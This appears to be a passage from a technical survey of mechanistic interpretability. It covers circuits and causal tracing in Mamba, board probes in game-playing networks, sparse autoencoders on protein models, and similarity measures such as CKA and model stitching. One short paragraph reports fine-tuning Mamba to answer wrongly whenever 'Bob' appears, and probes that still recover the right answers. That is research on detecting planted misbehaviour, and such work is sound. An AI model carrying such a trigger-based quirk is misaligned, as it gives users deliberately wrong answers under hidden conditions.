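The method also helped repair an image generator by letting a person pick out, in about ten minutes, 20 neurons whose highest-activation images contained visible flaws. Switching these neurons off lowered the Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones) from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random neurons left it at 43.17. The test used images in which the faulty neurons were highly active, so typical images would probably improve less.

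Image generators now mostly use diffusion, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. Cirillo and colleagues describe work that trains a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model, finds the features for an unwanted concept, and multiplies them by a negative number during generation. The method fails if the autoencoder has no feature for the concept, and training doesn't guarantee that it will have one.

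### From transformers to Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network that reads text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. In simplified form, each block updates its memory h and computes its output y as

h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + B_t·x_t

y_t = C_t·h_t + D·x_t

Here x_t is the block's input at token t, D is fixed, and A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the input. A_t lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the earlier signal is kept. After ten tokens, 35% of a signal remains if A_t stays at 0.9, and 0.1% remains if it stays at 0.5. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it. Mamba has no MLP layers, but its blocks add to a residual stream.

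In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of the same size (2.8 billion parameters). They used causal tracing, but swapped the subject of the prompt instead of adding noise to it. For example, they ran each model on a prompt about Pelé's sport, restored one activation from a prompt about Michael Jordan's, and measured how much the probability of "basketball" recovered. Across 400 facts, the effects in Mamba were strongest, as in transformers, at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers.

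Mamba did not show the same division of work between components as Pythia. In Pythia, the MLP outputs matter at the subject but not at the end of the prompt, whereas no part of Mamba's blocks had a strong effect only at the subject. The fact-editing method ROME normally changes an MLP matrix, so Sharma and colleagues tried it on three other matrices in each Mamba block. Edits to all three worked across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output matrix worked best. As with GPT-J, edits succeeded in so many places that their success is weak evidence of where the model stores a fact.

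When a linear formula fitted to five examples replaced the step from subject to answer, it gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

Blocking attention was the hardest method to transfer to Mamba. In a transformer, a researcher can block information from passing directly from one token to another by cutting a single attention link. Mamba's convolution and memory mix earlier tokens together, so Sharma and colleagues could only block a token's information from all later tokens at once, which they did by replacing its contribution with an average. Blocking the words that state the relation lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%, but the experiment could not show which later token depended on those words.

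Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the indirect-object circuit in a Mamba model with 48 layers. Each prompt named three friends and then said that two of them gave something to someone, so the correct completion was the third friend's name. Patching the inputs of layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. To find which layers move names between tokens, they blocked this movement in every layer and restored it one layer at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every resulting set of restored layers. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it probably works mostly on each token separately.

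Researchers have also run ACDC and attribution patching on Mamba. Both returned sparse graphs, but neither method shows what the parts of the graph do. The apparent bottleneck at layer 39 is less specific than the circuit in GPT-2 small, where researchers could assign roles to individual heads, because a whole Mamba layer could contain several steps.

One difference is that the convolution in layer 39 passes each name to the following token, so the layer stores the name one position late. A researcher who looked for the name in the memory update at its own position would miss it. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports the same shift in a smaller Mamba model, in circuits that continue repeated sequences.

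Methods that use the residual stream needed the fewest changes. Paulo and colleagues steered Mamba with difference-of-means vectors, which changed the probability of a chosen behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer trained on the same text. Adding a vector to Mamba's memory also worked, but combining the two methods helped only slightly more. The tuned lens outperformed the logit lens at every layer. In the earliest layers, the logit lens mostly returned the input words, because Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them.

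Researchers fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever a prompt mentioned Bob. Probes trained on easy questions with Alice in the prompt still identified the right answers to hard questions with Bob, with an AUROC above 0.70. More recently, *WriteSAE* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to recurrent memory.

### Boards and plans in game-playing networks

Games are useful for testing probes because the rules determine the true state of the board. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Probes with a hidden layer recovered the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with more than 20% for linear probes.

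Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well if they predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. A disc is black if it belongs to that player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Colour therefore depends on an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which no linear probe can compute from those two facts. The model represented the board simply, but researchers had first described that representation in terms of colour, which was the wrong concept.

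Changing the represented board changed the model's moves to ones legal on the altered board. This is much better evidence that the model uses the representation than the probe scores are.

Other work has looked for plans in networks that play games. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the chess network Leela, using positions where it found a single best line of play. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, and patching showed that activations on the squares of future moves had unusually large effects on the current choice. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, for the route it would take and the direction of each push. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations made it follow different plans.

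In 2025, Bear Häon and colleagues found directions related to speed and movement in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions, and used them to steer a robot, although these models have no exact board against which to check such findings. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) cites a study from this year that applied sparse autoencoders to models of this kind.

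### Sparse autoencoders on proteins and genomes

A protein language model treats a protein as a text whose tokens are amino acids. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou trained sparse autoencoders on one such model, ESM-2. Biologists have already annotated many proteins with binding sites, structural patterns and other properties, so Simon and Zou did not need a language model to name the features.

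Up to 2,548 features per layer closely matched an annotation, together covering up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 single neurons per layer and 15 concepts. Part of the gap in matches arises because an autoencoder has many more features than the layer has neurons, so the number of different concepts is the fairer comparison. These results favour learned features more strongly than the recent work on neurons in language models does.

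Garyk Brixi and colleagues did the same in 2025 for Evo 2, a genome model that combines convolutions with attention. Some of its features fired on the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and others on the remains of viruses in bacterial DNA. If a feature fires on a stretch of protein or DNA that has no annotation, this may be an error or a sign of something that biologists missed. Researchers can run a laboratory experiment to find out which, an option they rarely have for text.

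### Coverage of methods and architectures

Barez and colleagues trace circuit analysis back to 1992, when Lee Giles and others extracted finite-state automata (small diagrams of states and transitions) from recurrent networks. In 2019, Yair Lakretz and colleagues ablated units in a recurrent language model and found two that tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. Han Xuanyuan and colleagues described the neurons of graph networks with logical formulas in 2023, and Samuel Stevens and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on vision transformers in 2025.

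The tables give the first author and year of one example for each combination. A dash does not mean that nobody has tried it.

| Method | Convolutional networks | Recurrent networks | Transformer language models | Vision transformers | State-space models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling neurons from examples | Bau 2017 | Karpathy 2015 | Bills 2023 | – | – |
| Feature synthesis | Borowski 2020 | – | Thompson 2024 | Ghiasi 2022 | – |
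| Ablation or patching | Ghorbani 2020 | Lakretz 2019 | McGrath 2023 | Cirillo 2026 | Sharma 2024 |
| Circuit analysis | Olah 2020 | Giles 1992 | Wang 2022 | Zhang 2026 | Ensign 2024 |
| Probes or steering | Kim 2017 | Hewitt 2019 | Burns 2022 | – | Paulo 2024 |
| Sparse autoencoders | *The Missing Curve Detectors* 2024 | Wang, Ge 2024 | Bricken 2023 | Stevens 2025 | Wang, Ge 2024 |
| Lenses | Alain 2016 | Paulo 2024 | Belrose 2023 | – | Paulo 2024 |
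| Weight masks, pruning or edits | Csordás 2020 | Csordás 2020 | Hase 2023 | Zhang 2026 | Sharma 2024 |
| Readable by design | Koh 2020 | – | Madsen 2026 | ConceptTransformer 2022 | – |

| Method | Image generators | Mixture-of-experts models | Graph networks | Game-playing and robot agents | Protein and genome models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling neurons from examples | Bau, Zhu 2018 | Tigges 2026 | Xuanyuan 2023 | – | Simon 2024 |
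| Ablation or patching | Bau, Zhu 2018 | Tigges 2026 | – | Jenner 2024 | – |
| Probes or steering | – | – | – | Li 2022 | Simon 2024 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Work cited by Cirillo 2026 | – | – | Work cited by Sawant 2026 | Brixi 2025 |
| Weight methods | – | – | – | Kirkpatrick 2016 | – |
| Readable by design | – | Korznikov 2026 | La Rosa 2024 | Rusu 2016 | – |

A filled cell shows only that someone ran the method. Even basic findings about mixture-of-experts models seem to differ. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2026 work by Guo and others as evidence that the active units in these models remain polysemantic, while Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in the experts they tested had one main function. The two claims may concern units of different sizes. An expert can mix several functions even if each of its neurons has only one.

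### Measuring whether two layers are alike

If different networks learn the same features, an explanation of one could save work on another. Their neurons come in no shared order, so researchers cannot simply compare the first neuron of one with the first of the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between examples instead. Two layers get a high score if inputs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still lists it among the most widely used measures. Its linear version is

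CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X has one row for each example and one column for each neuron, with each neuron's average subtracted. Y is defined the same way for the other layer, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The two exclusive-or networks give the same four answers, but one counts active inputs and the other measures their difference. The CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.04, which correctly indicates that they work differently.

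Reordering the neurons, rotating the whole layer or multiplying all its activations by one number does not affect CKA, but rescaling a single neuron does. If h2 becomes ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller, the network still computes the same function, but the CKA between the old and new hidden layers is 0.82. Kornblith and colleagues accept this sensitivity because a measure that ignored every reversible linear change would give the same result for any layer with at least as many neurons as examples. They found that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts. Early layers were also similar across networks trained on different datasets, while later layers were not.

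### Tests that common measures fail

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tests whether such measures respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't. It compares CKA with two alternatives, PWCCA and the Procrustes distance, on the language model BERT. PWCCA finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose activations correlate most strongly. The Procrustes distance rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.

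One test deleted principal components (directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them), starting with the smallest. A measure detected the damage once the damage exceeded the difference between two models trained from different random seeds. As components were deleted, the accuracy of a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative fell from 80%.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then | Tells layers apart across seeds |
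|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% | No |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% | Yes, if four or five layers apart |
| CKA | 97% | 63% | Yes |

CKA missed so much because it gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose a layer has variance 10 along one direction and 1 along another. Deleting the second direction leaves a CKA of 0.995 with the original, even if that direction held all of the layer's information about a concept.

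PWCCA had the opposite fault, giving a smaller distance from layer 7 to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of a model with a different seed. In the broader tests by Ding and colleagues, the Procrustes distance did consistently well, but on one set of tasks no measure predicted performance on unfamiliar data better than chance. *ReSi* (2024) extends this approach by checking measures against both differences in models' predictions and groups of models built to be alike or different.

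Architecture can also affect similarity scores. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) warns that CKA may understate the similarity between layers of different types. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), recurrent networks clustered by architecture when compared using similarity scores. A low score between a transformer and a convolutional network is therefore hard to interpret.

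### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher runs the early layers of network A, converts the result with a simple learned map, and passes it to the late layers of network B:

output = late layers of B( M·h_A + c )

If the combined network works about as well as B alone, A's layer contains the information B needs in an accessible form. The map can be trained to improve the final output, or fitted by least squares to bring the converted activations as close as possible to B's, as described in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021).

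The exclusive-or networks show how far stitching can differ from CKA. The best linear map from the second network's hidden layer to the first's explains only 9% of the variance, but when the converted activations are passed to the first network's output layer, it gives the right answer on all four inputs. The map loses the count of active inputs but keeps the combination h1 − 2·h2, which is all the output layer uses. Successful stitching therefore shows that two layers are compatible for a task, which is weaker than showing that they represent the same things.

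### Evidence for shared features

CKA and stitching compare whole layers, so they don't identify which features two networks share. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia and Mamba models of similar size and recorded every feature's activation on a million tokens. They then matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly.

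| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture mattered only slightly more than changing the seed. Even two autoencoders trained on the same model did not fully agree, as the first row shows. Matching features usually appeared at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 tended to match one near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The neurons of the two models showed almost no similarity, and Wang, Ge and colleagues cite earlier work that found only 1–5% of neurons shared between transformers with different seeds.

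More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, but these were mostly simple features that fired on a particular word, suffix or punctuation mark. Autoencoders also find such features in networks with random weights, so the closest matches are the weakest evidence that the models have learned the same things. More complex features typically had matches between 0.3 and 0.8. The matched features tended to share a theme but differ in which examples activated them most.

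Similar activations don't guarantee similar computation either. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared Mamba circuits with transformer circuits and reported an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that more capable networks converge on a shared representation even when they process different kinds of data, such as images and text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. For example, if two layers each have 100,000 random, unrelated neurons, every pair of 100 examples is about equally far apart in both layers, so the layers' CKA similarity score is nearly 1.

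The correction repeatedly shuffles which example in one network is paired with which in the other, recalculates the score each time, and counts only similarity beyond what shuffling gives. This removed most of the convergence in global measures. Examples still had the same close neighbours across networks, but not at the same distances. One measure of neighbours, described in *RL's Razor* (2025), is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of examples that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both networks.

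*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the conclusion that only neighbourhoods converge. It compared vision and language models and found that similarity in how examples relate to one another remained after the correction, at both local and global scales, and generally grew with model capacity. The similarity was much weaker when the test also required distances to agree. Both papers find that representations match more closely in which examples are related than in their exact geometry.

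Barez and colleagues also find better support for shared algorithms and circuits than for a shared representation. For example, the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin appeared in two unrelated language models. An engineer can reasonably treat an explanation of one model as a hypothesis about another, but has to locate the parts again and repeat the ablations in the second model.
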